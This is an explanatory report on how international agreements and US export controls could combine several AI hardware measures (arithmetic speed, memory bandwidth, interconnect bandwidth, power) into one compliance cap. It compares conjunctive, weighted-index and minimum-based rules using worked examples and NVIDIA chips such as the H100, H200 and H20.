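# Aggregation rules for combining several AI hardware limits into one cap

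## Four hardware quantities, three rules and one worked example

Several draft international agreements would restrain advanced AI by limiting the hardware it runs on. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips for training, the stage at which a model learns from data, and more chips to answer users afterwards. Governments can control chips because they are physical goods, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this as one reason for treating computing power as a promising place to check compliance.

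Limits on AI hardware usually count arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe thresholds on either the total number of operations or the number per second. Of the eight proposals they reviewed, five would also restrict bandwidth (how fast data moves) or latency (how long it takes to arrive), and five would monitor power consumption.

An agreement that limits several quantities at once needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the measurements into one verdict, compliant or in violation. The rule might require every quantity to stay under its own limit, add the quantities up into a score, or count only the scarcest one. The choice matters because the same hardware can pass under one rule and fail badly under another.

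### What each quantity contributes

Four quantities, or dimensions, matter here: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and electric power.

Arithmetic speed is the number of additions and multiplications the hardware can perform each second, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so arithmetic speed sets the upper limit on how fast a system can work. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022 and now a common yardstick, performs about 989 trillion of these operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind.

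Chips rarely reach that limit, because data must first get to the arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and those units, about 3.35 terabytes per second on an H100. *MLSYSIM* (Reddi, 2026) uses the example of LLaMA-3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, too much for the 80 gigabytes on one H100, so the model needs two. To produce one token, a fragment of a word, for one user, the two chips must read every parameter once, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.07 milliseconds (own calculation, ignoring all other delays), so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

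Serving many users together makes memory less of a bottleneck, because each pass through the parameters serves all of them. How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover on an H100 at a batch of about 300 tokens, above which arithmetic rather than memory limits speed. Engineers describe the difference by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a task performs per byte of data moved. Arithmetic intensity depends on the task rather than the chip, so it will be hard to express what a fleet of chips can do as a single number.

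Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data. When two chips each calculate half of a large multiplication, they have to swap partial results before either can go on. Training across thousands of chips repeats such exchanges constantly, so with slow links a large cluster behaves more like a collection of small ones. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), chips that each hold a full copy of the model and work on different data put traffic on the links when they pool their results, while chips that each hold a piece of the model have to communicate more often.

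Electric power is a supply, not a speed, and the other three quantities depend on it. Moving data uses a surprisingly large share of it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few. Power is attractive to inspectors because operators cannot easily hide how much a building uses, but inspectors can learn less from it about what the building uses the power for.

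### Why a cap on one quantity is not enough

Reddi calls a constraint binding when relaxing it would speed up the whole system the most. The other constraints are slack. The binding constraint changes with the workload, as the example of one user and three hundred users shows. A cap on arithmetic speed therefore restrains tasks limited by arithmetic but has very little effect on those limited by memory. A builder who has reached the cap can still buy more memory bandwidth and get more useful work out of the same permitted arithmetic.

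Hardware can easily improve on one measure while staying the same on others, as NVIDIA's H200 shows. Patel and Singh report that it kept the H100's arithmetic speed (about 990 trillion operations per second) and 700-watt power rating, but raised memory bandwidth by 43 percent, from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes per second. NVIDIA aimed the upgrade at the token-by-token stage of answering users, so it was a commercial choice and not evidence that anyone was evading a cap. But under an agreement that measured only FLOP/s, or only watts, the H200 would count the same as the H100.

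A cap on power alone would also let computing speed grow, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 delivers 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, and its B200 delivers about 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts. A party that replaced its A100s with B200s on a fixed power budget would multiply its arithmetic speed by about 2.9 (own calculation from the ratings that Patel and Singh list, counting only the chips' power consumption).

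One hardware quantity can only partly substitute for another. More memory bandwidth does not speed up a task that already keeps the arithmetic units busy, and extra chips do little for a training run limited by the links between them. This could be a reason to keep arithmetic as the main measure and treat the rest as supporting evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) leans toward this approach. It calls operation counts strong as a primary trigger, but adds that practical training capacity also depends on factors such as interconnect bandwidth. This approach still needs an aggregation rule to determine how the supporting evidence should affect the verdict.

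### Putting four units on one scale

FLOP/s, bytes per second and watts cannot be added together because they are different units. Normalisation solves this by dividing each measurement by its ceiling, the limit that the parties agreed for that dimension.

x = measured value ÷ ceiling

A value of 1.0 is exactly at the ceiling, 0.5 is half of it, and 1.2 is 20 percent over. Suppose the parties set the ceilings for arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth at what 10,000 H100s provide. A fleet of 10,000 H200s then has a value of 1.0 for arithmetic speed and 1.43 for memory bandwidth, which shows an upgrade that FLOP/s alone would not.

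Adding hardware quantities without first dividing each by a reference value lets the choice of units distort the weights. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pricing unit for computing capacity, due to Kohlenberg, that multiplies a chip's raw specifications by weights and adds the results. Arithmetic speed has a weight of 0.50 and memory bandwidth 0.20, so arithmetic should count two and a half times as much. But of an H100's 1,192.5 points, bandwidth supplies 670, or 56 percent, and arithmetic only 41 percent (shares are own calculations). Bandwidth contributes this much because the formula measures it in gigabytes per second, and an H100 has 3,350 of them. In terabytes per second, the same bandwidth would supply only 0.67 points. The unit then divides the total by 1,192.5 so that an H100 equals 1, but dividing after the addition leaves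 the proportions unchanged.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for their own unit, replacing the reference machine leaves all relative results unchanged. This is reassuring for a price, where only ratios matter, but less so for a cap, which depends on absolute values. Halving every ceiling preserves the ranking of fleets but doubles every normalised value, so a party at 0.6 moves to 1.2 and exceeds the cap.

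### Three rules, three fleets

Call the four normalised values x1 for arithmetic speed, x2 for memory bandwidth, x3 for interconnect bandwidth and x4 for power. The three rules are:

- **Conjunctive thresholds:** max(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≤ 1. The largest value must not exceed 1, so a breach of any one ceiling is a violation.
- **Weighted index:** w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 ≤ 1. The weights w1 to w4 express how much each dimension counts. With equal weights, each is 0.25 and the index is the ordinary average.
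- **Minimum-based cap:** min(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≤ 1. The smallest value must not exceed 1. The idea behind it comes from a performance model in which the scarcest input sets the pace.

The minimum-based cap also appears in legal texts as a joint trigger, which applies only when hardware exceeds all thresholds. The logic is the same because all four values exceed 1 exactly when the smallest one does.

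Three invented fleets make the differences concrete. The index uses equal weights.

| Fleet | FLOP/s | Memory | Interconnect | Power | Largest value | Index | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 (passes) | 0.90 (passes) | 0.9 (passes) |
| B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 (fails) | 0.90 (passes) | 0.3 (passes) |
| C | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 (fails) | 1.15 (fails) | 0.4 (passes) |

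Fleet A is a tenth below every ceiling and passes all three rules. Fleet B has little arithmetic capacity and a lot of memory bandwidth, which would suit a business that answers users one token at a time. It has the same index as A because being 0.7 under the arithmetic ceiling more than offsets being 0.6 over the memory ceiling. Fleet B therefore fails only the conjunctive rule.

Fleet C exceeds three of the four ceilings, one of them by 80 percent, but still passes the minimum-based cap because its links are slow. Whether it should pass depends on what the agreement is for. If the parties fear a single training run spread over the whole fleet, slow links are a handicap and C may be less dangerous than it looks. If they also worry about millions of copies of a finished model working separately, the links hardly matter, and C can do more of that work than A.

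### One family of formulas

The three rules look like separate inventions. Mathematically they are three settings of one formula, the power mean:

M(r) = (w1·x1^r + w2·x2^r + w3·x3^r + w4·x4^r)^(1/r)

M is the r-th root of the weighted average of the values raised to the power r, where the weights are positive and sum to 1. When r = 1, M is the weighted index. M approaches the largest value as r goes to infinity and the smallest as r goes to negative infinity. Cook (2009) sets out these limits for the unweighted version, along with the harmonic mean (r = −1) and the geometric mean (r = 0, also as a limit), which both lie between the minimum and the arithmetic mean.

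For the three fleets, with equal weights, the family gives these values (own arithmetic):

| Setting | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Weighted index (r = 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Quadratic mean (r = 2) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Maximum (r → ∞) | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

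The values in each column never decrease as r increases down the table. The reference page *Means* states this as a general theorem for weighted means, which strictly increase with r unless all the values being averaged are equal (there is an exception for zeros). Fleet A has equal values, so the exponent doesn't change its mean. Fleet C crosses from compliance to violation just below r = 0, and fleet B does so somewhere between r = 1 and r = 2. The exponent can be read as setting how far a shortfall on one dimension may excuse an excess on another.

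For negative exponents, Cook defines the mean as zero whenever one of the values is zero. If a cap used this convention, a warehouse of chips with no links between them would score zero under both the minimum and the harmonic mean, however fast the chips were.

With the same ceilings and weights that sum to 1, the minimum is never above the index, and the index is never above the maximum. Any fleet that passes the conjunctive rule therefore passes the index, and any fleet that passes the index passes the minimum-based cap. Fleets B and C show that the reverse does not hold. This nesting can fail if the weights do not sum to 1. If negotiators gave each dimension a weight of 0.3, for a total of 1.2, fleet A would score 1.08 and fail the index even though it is within every ceiling.

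At equal ceilings, the conjunctive rule is stricter than the minimum rule, but the parties don't have to keep the cap at 1. An index cap of 0.8 would make A and B fail. An equal-weight index cap of 0.25 would be stricter than the conjunctive rule, because any single value above 1 would push the index past 0.25. It would also forbid a fleet at 0.3 on every dimension, so few parties would sign it.

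With a lower cap of 0.35 on the minimum, fleet C and the balanced fleet A both fail, but fleet B still passes with its memory bandwidth 60 percent over the ceiling. No positive cap on the minimum can guarantee that a fleet respects all four ceilings, because one very low value is always enough to pass. So strictness at equal ceilings does not settle which rule is better. Negotiators can adjust strictness afterwards, but they cannot so easily change which kinds of fleet a rule lets through.

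### Three tests

**Gaming** is measured by how much useful computing power a builder can add while remaining compliant. It is not measured by how many ceilings the builder exceeds, because some excess is harmless. For example, Fleet C could double its arithmetic speed and still pass the minimum-based cap, but this would help little with tasks limited by the links.

**Sensitivity to chosen numbers.** The parties negotiate the ceilings and weights, and nobody will know the right ones exactly. A rule is fragile if a modest change in these numbers reverses its verdicts. If the parties cut the memory ceiling by a quarter, Fleet B's memory value rises from 1.6 to 2.13 and its index from 0.90 to 1.03, so it now fails the index. The other two verdicts stay the same, because Fleet B's smallest value is still 0.3 and it already violated the conjunctive rule.

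**Verification from one dimension.** Inspectors will not see all four quantities equally well. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. For closer monitoring, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. According to an analysis by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses, link bandwidth and power, but using them requires access to the chip and confidence that nobody has altered it. The three rules differ in what an inspector can conclude from a single trustworthy reading, most likely power. A reading of 1.2 for fleet C proves a violation under the conjunctive rule but is inconclusive under the other two.

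## Measuring the inputs before they are combined

All three rules use the same four normalised values, so a measurement flaw can change the verdict under any of them. Fleet A is at 0.9 on every dimension and passes all three. Suppose the parties set the arithmetic ceiling using one way of counting operations, and the builder reports its speed using another that gives twice the number. Fleet A's arithmetic value becomes 1.8 without any new chips. It then fails the conjunctive rule, and its equal-weight index rises to 1.13, which also fails (own calculation). It still passes the minimum-based cap because its other three values are still 0.9. The same doubling would move a fleet at 0.6 for arithmetic and 1.2 for everything else from passing that cap to failing it, also without any new chips.

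### Counting arithmetic

US export controls measure a chip's speed as Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the inputs

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under the main US control on advanced chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

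Even the word "operation" needs a definition. AI chips multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting this step as two operations. If an agreement counted steps instead, the H100's figure would fall from 990 trillion to 495 trillion.

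Number formats are a bigger problem, because a plain count of operations treats a 4-bit multiplication as equal to a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA added hardware support for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2016 and for 4-bit floating-point formats in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of NVIDIA's progress, for mixing formats. They find that mixing them nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

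Multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. If a chip's speed doubles each time the length of the numbers is halved, it does 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 1,980 trillion at 8 bits and 3,960 trillion at 4 bits, and its TPP is 15,840 in all three formats. The correction is exact only when halving the length doubles the speed. A chip that ran 4-bit work six times as fast as 16-bit work would have a TPP of 15,840 at 16 bits and 23,760 at 4 bits (own arithmetic). An agreement should probably count the highest figure, because otherwise a builder could report the format with the lowest TPP.

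TPP also includes a judgement about usefulness, since a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. If developers learn to do the same work in 4 bits with little loss of quality, they get up to four times as many useful operations from the same TPP.

Sparsity can double the count again. Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero or close to it, and NVIDIA's chips since 2020 can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Skipping half the multiplications can at best double the speed, which would give the H100 a TPP of 31,680. The usual figure of 15,840 is the dense one, which assumes the chip performs every multiplication. It is more cautious because the sparse figure applies only to data with the right pattern of zeros.

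### The US rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, now uses TPP together with a measure of memory. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials decide case by case if a chip meets two conditions:

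- TPP below 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

DRAM is the main type of working memory in computers, so the second condition limits memory bandwidth. The test is a conjunctive rule with two dimensions, so a chip that fails either condition goes back to the presumption of denial. A chip that meets both gets only a more open review, and applicants must also meet conditions on supply, security and end users.

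The Bureau cites the H200 as a chip that qualifies. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is 15,840 if the count is dense and 31,680 if it is sparse. Only the dense count is below 21,000, so the Bureau must be using it. Dividing the H200's ratings by the two thresholds gives 0.75 for arithmetic and 0.74 for memory, compared with 0.75 and 0.52 for the H100. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is at 1.71 for arithmetic, which is enough to disqualify it (own calculations from the ratings given earlier).

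Applicants must declare five figures for each chip: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, copackaged DRAM capacity (the amount of memory in the same housing as the processor) and peak power at maximum TPP. They must also explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. Only the first two figures have thresholds. Officials can take the other three into account, but the Bureau published no formula for doing so.

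An independent laboratory in the United States must then review every shipment before export and confirm that the first four figures are no higher than the applicant declared. The Bureau does not list power for this check, though the laboratory may also look at other features. The laboratory can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip.

The Bureau does not set a sample size. If one chip in a hundred were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 from a large batch would miss all the faster chips about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time (own calculation). Sample size matters less if the concern is that a whole product line has false specifications, because testing any one chip would reveal it.

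The rule also limits volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. Because both totals are for the same product, TPP cancels out and the limit is half the number of chips shipped to US customers. Measuring in TPP would matter if the Bureau pooled several products, because a seller could then fill its allowance with whichever chips had the most memory bandwidth per unit of TPP.

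The two thresholds appear to be unchanged. The Federal Register's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule lists no corrections, although the latest date in the entry is 21 January 2026. In November the Bureau amended the same parts of the regulations through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Neither the Bureau's summary of that rule nor the list of main changes in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions the January thresholds, though either could have left out a small edit.

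The November rule leaves out memory bandwidth, which the same agency used to judge single chips in its January rule. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains this as the total TPP of all the advanced chips and the equipment that contains them. About 757 H100s or the same number of H200s would reach the limit, although the H200s would have 43 percent more memory bandwidth (own calculation).

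Parallel rules can also set different thresholds. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that a US tariff on advanced chips uses performance parameters similar but not identical to those in the January rule, which took effect the same day.

### Where one dimension ends and the next begins

A chip can read memory that is not its own, such as memory next to another processor, over the same kind of link that carries traffic between chips. If the definitions are careless, the bandwidth of this link could count as both memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, or as neither.

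The notes to the January rule prevent both mistakes by counting each link exactly once. The applicant leaves bandwidth to remote memory out of the DRAM total if they have already included it in interconnect bandwidth. All other bandwidth to DRAM must go into the DRAM total, wherever the memory is.

The notes are less clear about whether a doubtful link counts towards memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The definition of interconnect bandwidth is very broad, covering all of a chip's inputs and outputs. An applicant near the memory threshold has a reason to count the link as interconnect, because interconnect bandwidth has no threshold. Officials would still see the declared figure and could refuse the licence.

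A hypothetical chip shows how much the label can matter. It reads its own memory at 6,000 GB/s, accesses remote memory at 800 GB/s and exchanges other data at 1,000 GB/s. The memory ceiling is 6,500 GB/s, close to the US threshold, and the parties have added an interconnect ceiling of 2,000 GB/s. The index weights memory and interconnect at 0.5 each (all figures are our own).

| Remote link counts as | Memory value | Interconnect value | Conjunctive rule | Index | Plain sum |
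|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.05 | 0.50 | fails | 0.77 | 7,800 GB/s |
| Interconnect | 0.92 | 0.90 | passes | 0.91 | 7,800 GB/s |

The conjunctive verdict changes because counting the link as memory pushes memory over its ceiling, while the interconnect has room for it. The plain sum stays the same because 800 GB/s moves from one term to the other. With unequal weights, the total would change. For example, with weights of 0.7 for memory and 0.3 for interconnect on the raw figures, moving the link to the interconnect lowers the total from 5,060 to 4,740, so the same chip would go from exceeding a cap of 5,000 to meeting it.

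The index in the table changes even though its weights are equal, because normalisation divides the two bandwidths by different ceilings. Moving an amount of bandwidth b from memory to interconnect changes the index by

b × (w3/c3 − w2/c2)

where w2 and w3 are the weights for memory and interconnect, and c2 and c3 are their ceilings. The change is zero only when both ratios are the same. In this example the interconnect ceiling is lower, so each gigabyte per second adds more to the index there. A builder under the index would want to call the link memory, and the same builder under the conjunctive rule would want to call it interconnect.

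Both dimensions must also count traffic in the same way for the plain sum to stay fixed. The Bureau defines interconnect bandwidth as the total in both directions, so a link that carries 400 GB/s each way counts as 800. Its definition of DRAM bandwidth does not mention direction. If an applicant's DRAM figure included only the 400 GB/s that the chip can read, moving the link from one dimension to the other would change even the plain sum.

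The January rule excludes links between dies in the same package from interconnect bandwidth. A die is a piece of silicon, and a package is the housing around one or more dies. NVIDIA has built its main data-centre chips from several dies since 2024, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the custom interface that connects them. A link between two dies in separate packages counts, but if the manufacturer puts the same dies in one package, the link is left out of the declared bandwidth even though it has probably become faster.

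This exclusion is defensible because a package with two closely connected dies works much like one large chip, and nobody counts the wiring inside a single die. But the exclusion gives designers a reason to build bigger packages. A ceiling on interconnect bandwidth would gradually become less effective unless the agreement also limited the arithmetic speed of each package.

An operator could also try to stay under the November threshold by splitting its chips between two sites. The Bureau therefore adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The law firm expects the method for adding up this computing power to be a key issue in industry comments.

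### Peak and sustained speed

These speeds are peak figures, which hardware reaches only when nothing slows it down. The two H100s that ran LLaMA-3 70B for a single user sustained roughly 0.3% of their peak (own calculation from the times given earlier).

A ceiling on peak speed favours operators who keep their chips busy. Two fleets with the same TPP can do very different amounts of work, because poor software or slow memory often leaves arithmetic units idle. Sustained speed is much harder to define, though a ceiling on it would seem fairer. The parties would have to agree on a test workload, and a builder could then design hardware that does badly on the test but well on everything else. An operator could also run the test inefficiently on purpose. Although peak speed overstates what most systems deliver, it depends only on the hardware and a laboratory can check it before anyone uses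 the chip, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

The overstatement is likely to grow for tasks limited by memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At these rates, a chip's TPP would rise about elevenfold in five years, while its memory bandwidth, and with it the speed at which it answers a single user, would rise a little under threefold (own calculation).

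### Memory capacity, chip power and facility power

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip, and memory bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read it. LLaMA-3 70B needs two H100s. A single chip with 160 gigabytes of memory and the H100's bandwidth could hold the model and would not have to exchange partial results with a second chip, but it would take about 42 milliseconds to read all the parameters, twice as long as the two H100s (own calculation).

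A ceiling on bandwidth alone favours builders with large, slow memory, who can fit big models on few chips and rely less on the interconnect, while a ceiling on capacity alone favours those who spread small, fast memory over many chips. The January rule sets a threshold for bandwidth but not for capacity. Its capacity declaration covers only memory in the same package, whereas its bandwidth figure includes memory outside the package, so a designer could add a lot of slower external memory without changing the declared capacity.

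Measured power depends on where the meter is. The January rule uses the peak power of a single chip, but an inspector outside a data centre measures the consumption of the whole building, including cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Ten megawatts is roughly equivalent to 10,000 H100s, or 1,000 watts per chip. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, which leaves about 300 watts per chip for everything else in the building (own calculation from rounded figures).

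A ceiling on facility power rewards efficient buildings. An operator that cut the 300 watts of overhead per chip to 100 could run 12,500 H100s on the same 10 megawatts. The ceiling also penalises parties in hot climates, who need more cooling for the same computing power. A ceiling on the chips' combined power ratings avoids both effects, but it requires an accurate count of the chips, which a meter on the building cannot provide.

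The chip's power rating also depends on which parts it covers. NVIDIA sells "superchips" that combine an ordinary processor with one or two AI chips, so a rating for the whole device includes power that the AI chips don't use. A builder that bought the same parts separately could declare a lower figure for the same AI hardware.

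## Conjunctive thresholds, where any breach is a violation

Once the parties have agreed how to measure each quantity, the simplest rule is to set a ceiling on each one and treat any breach as a violation. With two ceilings, for example on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the permitted fleets fill a rectangle on a graph. A third ceiling turns the rectangle into a box, and each further ceiling adds another dimension in the same way.

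### The box and its corner

Unused room under one limit does not raise another limit. Fleet B has an arithmetic value of 0.3, but its memory ceiling is still 1.0, the same as for a fleet with three times its arithmetic speed.

The most capable permitted fleet sits at the corner of the box, where all four values are 1.0. No other permitted fleet exceeds it on any dimension, and extra capacity does no harm even when a task can't use it, so no permitted fleet can beat it at any task that depends only on these four quantities. Negotiators should therefore judge the cap by whether they could accept a fleet that reaches every ceiling. They can do this without predicting which tasks will matter or how the quantities interact.

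Suppose the ceilings equal what 10,000 H100s provide. Over a 90-day training run, the corner fleet could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, or 3.1 × 10^25 if it sustained 40 percent of peak. It could instead run 5,000 copies of LLaMA-3 70B on two chips each, producing about 238,000 tokens per second with one user per copy (own calculations). The parties should lower the arithmetic ceiling if they are worried about the amount of training, and the memory ceiling if they are worried about the rate of token production.

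Combining several ceilings also limits the gain from more efficient chips. If the power and arithmetic ceilings were both set at the level of 10,000 H100s, the power ceiling would allow 7,000 B200s, but the arithmetic ceiling would allow only 4,400 (own calculation, counting only the chips' power).

### A missing ceiling: the H20

A conjunctive rule limits a builder only on the dimensions that the parties have listed. If they leave out memory bandwidth, a builder can keep adding it without breaking the rule or hiding anything. Improving an unlisted dimension is the main way to game a conjunctive rule, and NVIDIA's H20 chip shows how well it can work.

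The US controls of October 2023 measure data-centre chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with newer, non-planar transistors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the density test stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer splits a chip with a TPP of 15,840 into four, each has a TPP of 3,960, below the main threshold of 4,800. But each also has a quarter of the silicon, so the density stays the same.

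The thresholds form a staircase:

| TPP | Density at which the control starts |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Any density |

The rule is only partly conjunctive. A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to trigger the control, but below that a chip must reach both a TPP threshold and a density threshold. Controls on the lower tier are also lighter, since exporters can ship many of these chips after notifying the Bureau, unless it objects. The technical notes resolve two of the counting problems described earlier by requiring the dense TPP figure and, if different number formats give different values, the highest one.

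The control has no threshold for memory bandwidth. It also dropped the previous year's limit on interconnect bandwidth, as the National Law Review (2023) noted. The Bureau told one commenter that it was retaining this limit, but the text of the control does not include it.

According to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025), NVIDIA designed the H20 specifically to comply with US restrictions. The table compares the H20 with the H100.

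| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.20 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.00 |
| Power | 700 W | 400 W | 0.57 |

The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet, with the 16-bit speed halved because the datasheet gives the sparse figure. The H20 figures come from the trade press. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives the speeds and memory, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* repeats them and adds the power rating. The TPP values and ratios are this report's own calculations. They fit the comparison in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), which puts the H200 at over six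 times the H20's processing power. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100.

The H20's TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with that TPP avoids the control if it has more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, which keeps its density below 3.2. At a TPP of 2,400, it would need more than 1,500 square millimetres (own calculations). NVIDIA probably kept the TPP below 2,400 because reaching it would have doubled the silicon required. It had no such reason to cut memory bandwidth.

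The H20 is faster than the H100 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Two H20s need about 17.5 milliseconds to read all the parameters of LLaMA-3 70B, compared with 21 for two H100s, so they answer a single user about 19 percent faster. The H20 stays ahead up to a batch of about 44 tokens. At a batch of 300 tokens, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast (own calculations, ignoring all other delays).

The 2023 thresholds also apply to each chip separately, so they don't limit the number of chips a buyer can get. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* warned that exports of more than 1.3 million H20s to Chinese technology companies were pending. Together, those chips would have the arithmetic speed of about 194,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.55 million (own calculation). The think tank adds that Tencent, one of the buyers, had already installed H20s in a facility used to train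 a large model. A buyer with enough chips can still train large models, though the slow arithmetic on each chip makes training less efficient.

The US government closed this gap about a year and a half after the rule took effect. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that H20 exports to China would need a licence (NVIDIA, 2025). The requirement also covers chips with similar bandwidth, according to *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*. NVIDIA still sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. The January 2026 rule includes a memory threshold.

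Ceilings on other dimensions can partly make up for a missing one, because every chip that adds memory bandwidth also uses power and adds links. Suppose an agreement limits whole fleets, again to what 10,000 H100s provide, and a builder buys only H20s (own calculations):

| Ceilings in the agreement | Largest permitted H20 fleet | Memory bandwidth compared with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 66,900 | 8.0 times |
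| Arithmetic and power | 17,500 | 2.1 times |
| Arithmetic, power and interconnect | 10,000 | 1.2 times |
| All four | 8,375 | 1.0 times |

A power ceiling removes most of the excess even when memory has no limit of its own. This is encouraging for negotiators who worry about leaving out a limit, but the table probably understates the problem. NVIDIA designed the H20 for rules that limited neither power nor interconnect bandwidth. If the rules limited both, a company could choose slower links and get more memory bandwidth out of each watt. Adding more limits is safer, but it also gives inspectors more to measure.

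### Ceiling ratios as hidden weights

A conjunctive rule has no explicit weights, but the ratios between its ceilings have a similar effect because they determine which chip designs can reach all the ceilings at once. Ceilings based on 10,000 H100s allow about 295 operations per second for every byte per second of memory bandwidth. A fleet of H100s has exactly this ratio, so it can reach every ceiling together. A fleet of H200s reaches the memory bandwidth ceiling at about 6,980 chips, when it is at only 70% of the arithmetic ceiling. A fleet of H20s is at just 13% of the arithmetic ceiling when it reaches the bandwidth ceiling (own calculations).

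Parties that have already invested in one kind of chip therefore have reason to argue about the ratios between ceilings. A country with many H200s gains nothing from a higher arithmetic ceiling, but it could expand its fleet by 43 percent if the memory ceiling rose by the same percentage and the power and interconnect limits left room. The January 2026 thresholds happen to suit the H200 well, since they allow about 202 operations per byte at 16 bits and the chip performs 206 (own calculation).

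A ratio that suits today's chips will not suit later ones, because arithmetic speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a fleet of new chips at the arithmetic ceiling would use only about a quarter of its memory-bandwidth allowance after five years (own calculation, assuming the ceilings fitted the chips at the start). Most builders wouldn't need the rest, but a builder who wanted to run models rather than train them could design a chip that uses it.

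Raising a single ceiling brings a fleet into compliance only if the fleet breached no other ceiling. Fleet C would still be in violation if the parties raised its arithmetic ceiling by 80 percent, because its memory and power values are both 1.2 times their ceilings. Lowering a ceiling puts a compliant fleet in violation only if the fleet's value lies between the new ceiling and the old one. Fleet A, at 0.9 of every ceiling, complies until the parties cut one of them by more than a tenth.

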